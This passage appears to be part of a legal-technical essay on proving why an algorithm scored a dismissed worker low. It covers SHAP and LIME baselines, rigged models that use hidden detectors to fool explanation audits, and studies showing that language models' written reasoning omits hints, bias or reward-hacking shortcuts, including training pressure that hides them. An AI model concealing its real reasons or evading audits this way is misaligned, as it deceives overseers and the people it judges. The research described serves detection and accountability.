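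In a companion test with 30 people, a patient's sickness score was 5 with either a fever or a cough alone but only 2 with both. The Shapley values for a patient with both are +1 each, so each symptom appears to have raised the score. But removing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, so a lawyer who treated a feature's weight as a prediction of what would happen without that feature would get even the direction of the change wrong.

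### Compared with whom?

So far the weights have compared Nina with a worker who has neither flag. Many users of SHAP compare with a whole set of people instead. Suppose that half the company's staff have flag A in a given quarter and 10% have flag C. If the flags occur independently, Lundberg and Lee's rule for a model that simply adds up its features is:

weight = points per flag × (worker's value − average value)

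In the balanced model, this gives:

flag A: −8 × (1 − 0.5) = −4

flag C: −6 × (1 − 0.1) = −5.4

The average score is 55.4, and 55.4 − 4 − 5.4 is 46, so the weights still add up. But the "main reason" for Nina's score has switched from low activity to complaints, although her data and the formula are unchanged. Low activity now sets her apart less because half her colleagues have the same flag, whereas few have as many complaints.

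Both comparisons are valid. Comparing Nina with a worker who has no flags shows which deductions she received, while comparing her with the average worker shows why she scored below her colleagues. Under either comparison, her but-for score is 54 without flag A and 52 without flag C. If she wants to show that she lost her job because of her leave, the change in the main reason should not matter, but it may matter a great deal to a manager or juror who sees only a ranked list of reasons.

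American credit rules, which require lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, leave this choice largely open. Under the official commentary, as published by the Federal Reserve, lenders may compare an applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. Nina's employer does not have to follow these rules, but the first comparison can be applied to her case. The worker closest above her cut-off scores 52 and has only flag A. Compared with that worker, Nina does no worse on activity and loses 6 points on complaints, so the explanation would leave out the flag that came from her leave.

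The way a company records its data can also change the weights. Suppose it replaces flag A with B, which is 1 for normal activity and 0 for low activity. The formula becomes 52 + 8B − 6C, which gives every worker the same score as before. But if an engineer uses a row of zeros as the comparison, that row now represents someone with low activity and no complaints, so Nina's weight for activity becomes 0. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns about this problem, because what zero means in a dataset is often arbitrary. Comparing Nina with the average avoids it here, since activity gets −4 with either flag.

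*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites Google's advice to compare with a single case only when it is an "informative reference". That is reasonable, but opposing parties in a lawsuit may disagree about which case is informative. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the versions of Shapley values in use give such different results that the proof of uniqueness becomes "meaningless". A milder claim is that the proof guarantees one set of weights only after somebody has chosen the comparison and a way to treat missing features. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports that grouping ages into ranges moved age from first to fifth in importance for one person, with the same model.

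### The leave that the model never receives

Nina's claim is about medical leave, which does not appear in any of the three formulas. The system receives only her logged hours, which act as a proxy for leave (a proxy is a feature that carries information about something else). The company could truthfully say that leave was not an input and had a weight of zero, even though leave reduced her logged hours by 160 and put her below the 400-hour limit.

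Some versions of SHAP give weight to features that a model never uses. They fill in the missing features with values typical of people who share the known ones, so a feature can get credit because it is correlated with another. Suppose the company's records include a column for leave, and the workers with flag A are exactly those who took leave. In the balanced model, the −4 for activity would then split into −2 for activity and −2 for leave, although the formula ignores the leave column. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model that predicted the progress of diabetes. The model ignored seven of the ten available features, but this method still gave them weight.

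They regard this as a defect because someone checking for unfairness could wrongly conclude that the model uses a forbidden feature. But a weight of zero would be just as misleading in Nina's case. The −2 isn't conclusive either, because it reflects a pattern among the staff rather than the reason for her own missing hours.

Nina needs evidence from outside the model to link the leave to the score. Her timesheets would show that she usually works 40 hours a week and would have logged about 520 hours without the leave, so the leave caused flag A. A colleague who works 30 hours a week would log only 390 hours in a full quarter, so he would get flag A even if he took no leave. If he did take leave, it would not be a but-for cause of the flag.

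The leave might also have affected the complaints. If several customers complained because nobody answered their messages while Nina was away, and she would have stayed within the limit without those complaints, then the leave produced both flags. In the either-flag model, neither flag is a but-for cause of her dismissal on its own. But without the leave she would have had neither flag and would have scored 60, so the leave would be a but-for cause of the low score. An engineer who switched off the flags one at a time would miss the leave's effect.

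### Why a stored model can be better evidence than a manager

Rerunning a model has its difficulties, but the usual alternative, asking a manager, may be worse. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved, provided the law requires the right records. A manager may lie about the reasons for a decision or may not know them. The paper cites experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. The participants insisted that the others had not influenced them, however the researchers phrased the question. Similarly, a manager may sincerely believe that he would have dismissed Nina even if she had not taken leave, and be wrong.

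Statistics about human decisions are of limited use in proving an individual's case. In one experiment, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés that were identical except for the names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more interview requests. This is good evidence that some employers discriminated, but it cannot identify a particular applicant who would otherwise have got an interview. Rerunning the algorithm, by contrast, tests one real person's score.

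Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish the screener, the formula that scores people, from the trainer, the procedure that produced the formula from past data. People decide what outcome the trainer should predict, which past workers to include and which features to make available. An expert can repeat the training with different choices. If the company had trained its formula to predict work done per week on duty instead of total output, low quarterly hours might have lowered Nina's score less. Choosing total output does not prove a bad motive. But if the company claimed to value total output most, years of its own performance reviews might contradict that claim.

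The argument is persuasive about scores, and Nina's case supports it. A rerun can establish that she would have scored 54 without flag A more precisely than any manager's testimony could. But the argument explicitly depends on safeguards. Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to be required to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and they warn that without safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Their framework covers systems whose trainer, screener and training data are fixed and stored. Some online systems retrain constantly, and the company may have no copy of the version that scored a particular person.

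### What a rerun needs and what it proves

To rerun Nina's score, an expert needs the version of the model that the company used that day and her data as they stood then, including any errors since corrected. The settings have to match too, such as the 400-hour limit, the cut-off of 50, and the rules for rounding and missing entries. If the system had flagged the least active tenth of staff instead of using a fixed limit, the expert would need everyone's hours, much as in Houston.

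The sensible first step is to run the model with nothing changed. If it does not return 46, something differs from the original, and a result of 54 without flag A would prove little. If it does return 46, the expert can switch off each flag and then both together, which would reveal the problem with the either-flag model. Changing the hours themselves also requires justifying the replacement value. Nina would probably have logged 520 hours without leave, whereas 400 is only the smallest number that removes the flag.

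This proves what caused Nina's score, but it proves what caused her dismissal only if the company would have kept her at 54. That is easy to infer if the software automatically dismissed everyone below 50 and nobody else lost their job. But suppose a manager reviewed the file and considered the seven complaints serious enough for dismissal at any score. Flag A would then be a but-for cause of the 46 but not of the dismissal, and rerunning the software could not reveal this.

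Records of the manager's other decisions can help show whether the score caused Nina's dismissal. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that, with proper regulation, outsiders could see exactly when people overrode an algorithm. If the manager dismissed all thirty workers who scored below 50 and nobody above, Nina could argue that her score was decisive. If he kept ten of the thirty, she would have to find out why he didn't keep her.

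Under the credit rules, the reasons a lender must give for such mixed decisions depend on the stage at which the applicant failed. According to the Federal Reserve's text, a lender that refuses someone because of a score must give reasons from the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment. If the score is borderline and an employee makes the final decision, they must come from both. Under a rule like that, Nina's employer would at least have to say whether 46 was an automatic failure or left the decision to the manager.

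## Tests of feature-weight explanations when the two sides are opponents

Nina's expert could rerun the model only because the company handed it over. If the company instead keeps the model and gives her a list of feature weights it calculated itself, with customer complaints at the top, she has to decide how far to trust evidence her opponent produced. Some researchers have studied this problem by deliberately building models that make explanation methods give misleading results. Others have measured how much freedom an ordinary company has to choose a convenient explanation.

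### Models built to deceive

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built discriminatory models that looked harmless under two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of a person's record, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The numbers in that formula serve as feature weights.

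LIME and SHAP mostly query a model with artificial records that describe no real person. SHAP, for instance, combines some of Nina's values with other workers' values, and might produce someone on a 10-hour contract who logged 520 hours in 13 weeks. The researchers trained a detector to tell such records from real ones, then built a model that used a sensitive feature such as race or sex to decide about real people and an innocuous feature to decide about artificial records. As a result, LIME and SHAP attributed the model's decisions to the innocuous feature. The researchers tested this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants.

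*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack using criminal justice and credit data and found that the standard methods were still vulnerable. In all but one test, LIME or SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first for at most 5% of people. In the remaining test, the decoy still ranked first more often than the sensitive feature.

The trick could also spoil a but-for test. If an expert changes a worker's sex and leaves the rest of her record alone, the detector may treat the altered record as artificial and switch to the harmless rule. But anyone who read the code could find the detector, which would be strong evidence of intent. An employer that expected a court to order disclosure would be taking a large risk by using one.

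Researchers have proposed several defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). Rawal and colleagues avoid artificial records. Their method takes decisions a system has already made and uses random subsets of the features to learn how much each feature helps to predict them. On the rigged models, it ranked the sensitive feature first for more than 89% of people in every test. It can also include facts the system never received. They used it on a language model that screened résumés for IT jobs and found that race, gender and political orientation had negligible importance.

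This method could help a worker whose employer discloses past records and outcomes but not the model. However, it can give weight to a feature that is only correlated with the real cause, as some versions of SHAP did with a leave column that the model did not use. The result would justify asking for the model but would not prove but-for causation.

### Honest methods that disagree

A company can get a favorable explanation without rigging its model if it can choose among respectable methods that give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets.

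One test used a neural network that predicted defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features. Six explanation methods ranked the features, and 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more about news articles, where each word counts as a feature. Most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about photographs when the features were patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

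Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many such comparisons are unfair because the methods compute different quantities. One method might measure how quickly a score changes as a feature moves slightly, while another compares the person with an average, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods handle features that depend on each other or interact, and looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree.

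This is a good reply to anyone who thinks disagreement proves that a method is broken, but it helps a judge less. A company can truthfully present whichever quantity suits it, and a list headed "main reasons" does not show which quantity that was. Agreement between methods is not conclusive either, because engineers can train a model to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes doing this, treating the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting.

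The explanation also depends on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to pairs of different models that made the same prediction about the same case. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features, and 8% had none of the three in common. Random error did not cause these differences, since running SHAP ten times on the same model and input gave identical results.

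SHAP may have been right in each of these cases, since two models can reach the same result in different ways. In a lawsuit, the relevant model is the one that scored the worker, but the finding is a bigger problem for someone who cannot get that model and trains a stand-in on its past decisions. The news organisation The Markup had used a stand-in to audit Amazon's product rankings. When Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit, a second stand-in was equally accurate, at 69%, but SHAP ranked its features differently. Amazon could therefore blame an embarrassing finding on the auditor's choice of stand-in, and an employer could dispute a dismissed worker's evidence in the same way.

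### Regrouping age and race

Even when the model and the explanation method stay the same, a company can change an explanation by regrouping the data. Hwang and colleagues imagined a vendor that wants to use age in its decisions while an auditor checks its SHAP explanations. They used census records of 46,144 people in Virginia and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. For one person, sorting ages into 12 equal ranges cut the weight of age from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth. The vendor could defend the ranges as routine data preparation.

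The researchers then had software search for the age ranges that pushed age furthest down the list. An auditor might check such an explanation by adding up the weights and seeing whether the total matches the model's decision. The total still matched for at least 88% of people after the researchers regrouped ages, and for at least 98% after they merged racial categories. In a second task, predicting who had public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category brought the weight of race close to zero.

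Age moved by as many as 20 places in some of the paper's tests, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had retrained the model on the regrouped data, so the model itself may have come to rely less on age. The fall from first to fifth is more worrying because the model stayed the same. The imagined auditor was also in a weak position because she received only data that the vendor had already processed. An auditor who insisted on the raw data and the model's original inputs could calculate the weights herself.

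### Can these explanations serve the law's aims?

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that feature-weight explanations are useless or harmful when the two sides are opponents. They accept that the same methods can help when everyone shares a goal, as when engineers debug their own model.

Their argument starts from the law's aims. People are supposed to use an explanation to decide whether to trust a decision, to contest it or to do better next time, and a false explanation doesn't help with any of these. A company that expects a challenge has no incentive to reveal what is wrong with its system. Because a complex model has no uniquely correct explanation, the company can pick a harmless one that nobody can prove wrong. An outsider could check the explanation only by running the model, and someone who can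 run the model can test it for discrimination directly.

In American employment law, exposing a false explanation can help a worker, as it helped Reeves, so the claim that such an explanation is worthless is too strong. But the worker must prove that the explanation is false, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that she could.

Their assumption about incentives is mostly right once a dispute has begun. But they treat the firm that builds a system and the firm that uses it as one party, on the grounds that their interests typically align. An employer facing a lawsuit may prefer to blame its vendor, and in Houston neither the school district nor its teachers could check the teachers' scores. A worker might get a more candid explanation from whichever firm has less to lose.

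The claim that no explanation is uniquely correct has the most evidence. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one person's predicted income. SHAP gave a large weight to age, while a method based on counterfactual explanations gave the most weight to capital gains. On German credit data with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. They also trained two kinds of model to predict diabetes progression. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP's explanations of the same prediction could be quite different for each model.

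This evidence is convincing about feature weights but less convincing about but-for causes. Many counterfactual explanations can be true at once, as Nina's two were. If she can name the feature she objects to and have someone rerun the model without it, the company no longer chooses which explanation to give. The parties could still argue about what "without it" means, but that dispute is much narrower.

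Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, have since given the sceptical view a mathematical form. Bordt is one of the team. They call an explanation informative if it meets this condition:

R(models that fit the result and the explanation) < R(models that fit the result)

Here R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. An explanation is informative if it leaves a less complex set of models that could have produced the result. SHAP is not informative if all anyone knows is that the model is a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, but it is informative if the tree has only a few levels. Counterfactual explanations are informative if the company can guarantee that a small change in someone's data never causes a large jump in the score.

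The proof is about how much an explanation reveals about the model as a whole, but Nina needs far less than that. She may only have to prove that she would have scored 54 without flag A, even though this would reveal almost nothing about how a complicated model treats other workers.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with access should ignore the company's explanation and test the model, which is good advice. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) provide some support for it in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They adjusted a language model that predicts alleged human-rights violations, trying to reduce bias. SHAP's explanations became less faithful by one measure in all five training runs, but the differences between demographic groups did not shrink. The researchers therefore could not judge fairness from the change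 in the explanations and had to measure it separately. Still, an examiner should keep the company's explanation, because if her tests contradict it, a worker can offer the contradiction as evidence of pretext.

### What employers could do

An employer could fix its explanation method before any dispute. It would have to record the model version, the method and its settings, the comparison group and how it groups each feature. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a way to enforce this without disclosing the model. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment that locks in one model and one set of explanation settings. With each explanation, it then supplies a mathematical proof that it used them correctly.

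That would stop a company from changing methods after seeing who sued, but the company could still try several methods on past staff and commit to the most flattering one. The proof also would not expose a model with a hidden detector, because it would only confirm that the company had run SHAP correctly on a model built to fool SHAP.

The rule for choosing explanations also has to be precise. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested an imaginary company that claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but avoided any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor with the company's full code and stated rules would have found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, and 8 suspicious explanations in the first 100. Many explanations tie for the fewest changes, so a company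 can hide its preferences in how it breaks the ties. When the company claimed instead to minimise an exact measure of distance, 10 cases were enough to catch it.

If a neutral expert produces the explanation, the employer no longer chooses the method. The employer would have to give the expert the raw data and a way to run the model, and someone would have to pay for the work. The expert could follow the protocol in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which starts by checking that competing methods explain the same output at the same level of detail. But even a neutral expert would need the court to decide which question to answer: how Nina compares with an average colleague, or how she compares with one who has no flags. Rules on expert evidence would govern what the expert could say.

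Giving the worker's own expert access to the model deals better with deliberate deception. The employer would need to have kept the right version and to have a contract that lets it share the vendor's model, probably under a confidentiality order. The expert could run many tests just by submitting records and seeing the results, and could do more with the source code, including searching for hidden detectors. Bordt and colleagues warn that examining a system built by a large team takes considerable staff and money, which a dismissed call-centre worker is unlikely to have. They also say that an examiner would struggle to show that one reasonable design choice was improper.

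In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Rudin would avoid most of these problems by using models that people can read. She argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, and important decisions probably never require an opaque one.

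Krishna and colleagues say that complex models are often more accurate, which is the usual objection to Rudin's case, but the gap was small in Bordt and colleagues' tests. On the German credit data, a complex model was right 76% of the time, against 74% for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features. On the diabetes data, the figures were 74% and 71%. Neither dataset concerns employment, but both list a few facts about each person, much like call-centre records. Rudin's case is probably weaker for software that reads whole résumés, where there is no short list of features to add up.

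An employer that took Rudin's advice would have to disclose a formula like the ones in Nina's example and, in some cases, give up a little accuracy. SHAP would then be reliable but hardly necessary, because Nina could read the deductions herself. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this when the two sides are opponents. A company could still choose a feature such as logged hours because it penalises people who take leave, and the formula would not show that motive.

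## Asking a language model why it scored someone low

Formulas like the ones in Nina's case cannot interpret written text, so an employer who wants software to assess customer emails, call transcripts or a supervisor's notes may use a large language model instead. These models, which also run chatbots, produce text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Suppose Nina's company gives a model her quarterly file and its appraisal criteria, and the model returns a score of 46 with no list of deductions. Anyone with access can then type "Why did Nina get 46?" and receive a fluent paragraph within seconds.

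### What the answer is based on

The model generates that paragraph when asked and cannot look up the calculations that produced the 46. It produces a reply that fits whatever the company gives it, perhaps the file, the score and the question. If the company kept only the score, the model can only use Nina's file to produce reasons that would justify a 46. Asking again may produce different reasons, because these systems usually choose each piece of text partly at random. If the vendor has since replaced the model, the reply comes from a system that never scored Nina.

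The timing of the explanation also matters legally. If the company dismissed Nina in March and only asked the model in June to explain her score, the answer cannot have influenced the decision. But suppose the model produced a short assessment with the score, describing Nina as abrupt with customers, and the manager read it before signing the dismissal. Her abruptness might then be the manager's real reason, in the sense of the British *Abernethy* case, even if it had no effect on her score of 46 and the assessment therefore did not faithfully explain it.

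### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning is better evidence than a reply to a later question, because it is part of the text from which the model produces its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* that changing the reasoning can change the answer. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into the models' reasoning a reason to leave out an obvious item, such as Einstein. These items appeared in over 99% of lists without the inserted reason but in only 7% to 44% of lists with it, depending on the model and the reason.

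However, the model also receives Nina's file, so something in the file can affect the score without appearing in the reasoning. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this. In one test, models were given worked examples whose correct answer was always option A. They then chose A more often on new questions and gave other reasons for it. Another test used 2,592 questions about two people who differed in a trait such as race, age or disability, where the description left the answer open. The models sometimes followed a stereotype and attributed the choice to some other detail.

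Developers later trained models to reason at much greater length, but this reasoning still often omits what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, asked models questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%.

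*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on two newer but small models, which mentioned the user's opinion at rates of 22.5% and 12%. Telling the models to ignore the opinion lowered those rates to 1.9% and zero. An employer who tells a model to disregard medical leave should therefore not treat an explanation that omits leave as proof that the instruction worked.

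### Tests on job applicants

Luo and colleagues reproduce an example in which an older model, GPT-3.5, chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man (A) and a 26-year-old woman (B). The model preferred B in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred A in 70%. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to decide whether to interview job applicants and instructed them not to discriminate. They used real résumés and changed the names to suggest a different race or gender. In a simple test, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%,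 favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. Title VII protects white and male applicants equally, and since *Ames* they don't have to show anything more than other claimants do.

The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, whose decision flipped for 63 résumés when the race or gender signal changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases. This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to prove discrimination from saved reasoning, because the signal affected these decisions but a lawyer reading the text would have found no evidence of it.

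In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description. A language model, rather than the researchers, proposed traits that might affect the decisions, and software wrote two versions of each application, one with the trait and one without. The researchers counted a trait as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, unmentioned traits had effects of about 3 to 5 percentage points. Five models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names or similar cues. One also favoured Spanish speakers, although the job description did not ask for Spanish.

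In one example from their loan test, two versions of an application had identical finances and differed in one sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts as a serious concern, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would look reasonable alone. An employer could defend either one in good faith, and a worker would need to see the other version to notice the problem.

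Models differ widely in how often they mention applicants' traits. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related trait in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Grok sometimes described an applicant's background as irrelevant, so mentioning a trait doesn't prove that it influenced the model.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 constructed résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias linked to names in any of them, including Indian surnames associated with caste. But the models' decisions often didn't match the justifications they gave. For instance, when a résumé contained hidden instructions to the software, the stated reasons could become inconsistent with the decision or the qualifications, sometimes even though the decision stayed the same.

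### Is an incomplete explanation a false one?

Luo and colleagues call an explanation complete if it includes everything that affected the answer, and sound if everything it cites affected the answer. Most of the hint experiments test only completeness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short account of a huge calculation must leave things out, so an omitted hint does not prove that the rest of the explanation is false.

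They had some success in showing this. In their tests, when a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning text failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. But when the hint was a professor's suggestion, giving one model 16 attempts raised the chance that at least one text mentioned it to nearly 90%. That chance stayed below 50% for the other two models, and extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with dots changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the reasoning had some effect there.

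This is a fair defence of written reasoning as a research tool, but it doesn't help an employer much. Nina's manager received one explanation, not 16. If Nina claims that her leave counted against her, an explanation that lists four genuine complaints and omits the leave is misleading on the only point in dispute. But it does make pretext harder to prove. If the four complaints really did lower her score, she can't show that the stated reasons were false and has to show that they were incomplete.

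Some reasons are factually wrong, which is easier to prove. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose between short profiles in answer to quiz questions and to name what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. The profiles were of films and people in a quiz, not job applicants, and the models were fairly small. Still, if a model's assessment lists Nina's training as incomplete and the certificate is in her file, she can disprove it without an expert.

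### How training can hide a reason

Developers can train a model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. If they penalise its written reasoning, the model may learn to write different reasoning without changing what it does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses an existing training run that had put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning. Google looked for shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

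The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. But a developer can also put this kind of pressure on a major model by accident. Anthropic did so in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

For employers, the risk is that a vendor trains its model with penalties for mentioning pregnancy, race or sick leave, to make assessments look lawful. The assessments would stop mentioning these subjects, but the scores might not change. A model can also learn a forbidden rule without learning to state it. The study *Do models say what they learn?* trained a small model to decide loan applications by simple rules, such as approving all Canadians. The model learned to decide by nationality or gender but rarely cited either in its reasoning.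 A worker's expert would therefore want to know how the vendor trained the model, as well as what the model wrote about her.

### Reasons given afterwards

Hao and colleagues also tested the situation Nina would probably be in. They inserted a reason into a model's reasoning, then asked the model why the expected name was missing from the list. They collected 30,000 replies and counted how many acknowledged the inserted reason.

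| Model | Outrageous reason (such as hatred of humans) | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Most of the other replies gave a respectable reason instead, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. The rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers counted only clear acknowledgements and DeepSeek-R1 had often kept the expected name on its list despite the inserted reason. But neither factor easily explains the gap between the columns. A model was least likely to report disgraceful reasons, which matter most in a discrimination case.

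Asking the model directly doesn't reliably help. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models wrote that they saw no hint in a question while giving the answer the hint suggested. Asking for a reason can also produce one that the model would not otherwise have given. In Rastogi's pilot, models contrasted their choice with a rejected candidate in 20.8% of answers without being asked and in 72.5% when asked, and their accuracy did not change.

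### People do this too

This matters because managers may not know their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often don't. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with plausible theories about why someone would choose that way. These explanations are often right, but people guessing about a stranger's reasons could do about as well.

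In another experiment that year, Nisbett and Bellows had students read a woman's job application and rate her. They varied details such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The students were poor at identifying which details had affected their ratings, except when they rated her intelligence. Their accounts resembled the guesses of people who had only heard about the details.

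Choice-blindness experiments went further by getting people to explain choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many who missed a swap explained their choice by citing features of the face they had rejected, such as earrings that the chosen woman had not been wearing.

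The people with the photographs made quick choices with nothing at stake, and a manager who spends an hour on Nina's file and takes notes has more to draw on when explaining the decision. But a manager who approves thirty dismissals in a morning is in much the same position as those people, especially if a lawyer asks about one of the dismissals a year later, and may sincerely give the wrong reason.

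### Does the law hold machines to a stricter standard?

American discrimination law mostly treats a model's assessment the same way as a manager's, and the steps in *Burdine* are the same for both. The judge in the Houston teachers' case did apply a stricter standard, because he thought the teachers needed a way to recompute their scores, and nobody can recompute a principal's impression of a lesson. But he took the principle from a case about laboratory drug tests, so it is better described as a rule about measurements than about machines. European data protection law does single out automated decisions.

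Some philosophers think it is unfair to demand more from software than from people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) point out that people accept a human decision-maker's reasons without asking what happened in their brain. If courts accept a manager's testimony despite the stocking and photograph experiments, it seems inconsistent to reject a model's explanation because it may not match the underlying calculation. A stricter standard could also push employers back towards managers, who discriminate too. Roy and colleagues cite field experiments that found discrimination by human recruiters in the United States and India, and conclude that human screening does not guarantee fairness.

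Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that algorithms should sometimes be held to a higher standard of transparency than people, and employment has features that support this. A manager can be questioned under oath about what he remembers and punished for lying, whereas a model can't be punished and has no memory of its decision to be questioned about. One model may also rate workers at many companies, so a hidden bias in it would affect far more people than one manager's would.

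Distinguishing explanations from records would settle much of this question. Neither a manager's explanation of a low score nor a model's should count as proof of the cause without other evidence, so there is little reason to treat the two differently. But an employer can save a model and rerun it to test what caused the score, which it can't do with a manager. Requiring employers to keep the records needed for that test would set a stricter standard for models only because models can be tested this way.

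### How to test a stated reason

Testing a language model, like testing a scoring formula, depends on what the employer saved. The saved record has to include the company's instructions to the model, every document in Nina's file and the full output. A score and a summary are not enough. Roy and colleagues propose a design that records each assessment and separates the applicant's own text from the employer's rules, so that a reviewer can tell whether somebody slipped in an instruction. Companies that rent a model may not receive its full reasoning. Hao and colleagues left out commercial models because outsiders could not see their full reasoning.

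The expert again starts by rerunning the model with nothing changed. Rastogi turned off the randomness in his models, and all 1,264 repeated questions produced the original choice. Employers usually leave some randomness on, so one rerun proves little and the expert needs a hundred or more.

Repeated runs also turn the but-for question into one about frequencies. In the nursing example, Candidate A lost 74 times out of 100 as a man and 30 times out of 100 with the genders reversed. At most 30 of the 74 losses would have happened anyway, so gender made the difference in at least 44 of them:

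(74 − 30) / 74 ≈ 59%

A civil claim only has to be more likely true than not, so 59% would be enough if the judge accepted that a frequency can answer a question about one decision. If the second figure had been 50 instead of 30, the guaranteed share would have been 32%. The true share could still have been higher, but the runs alone would not have shown it.

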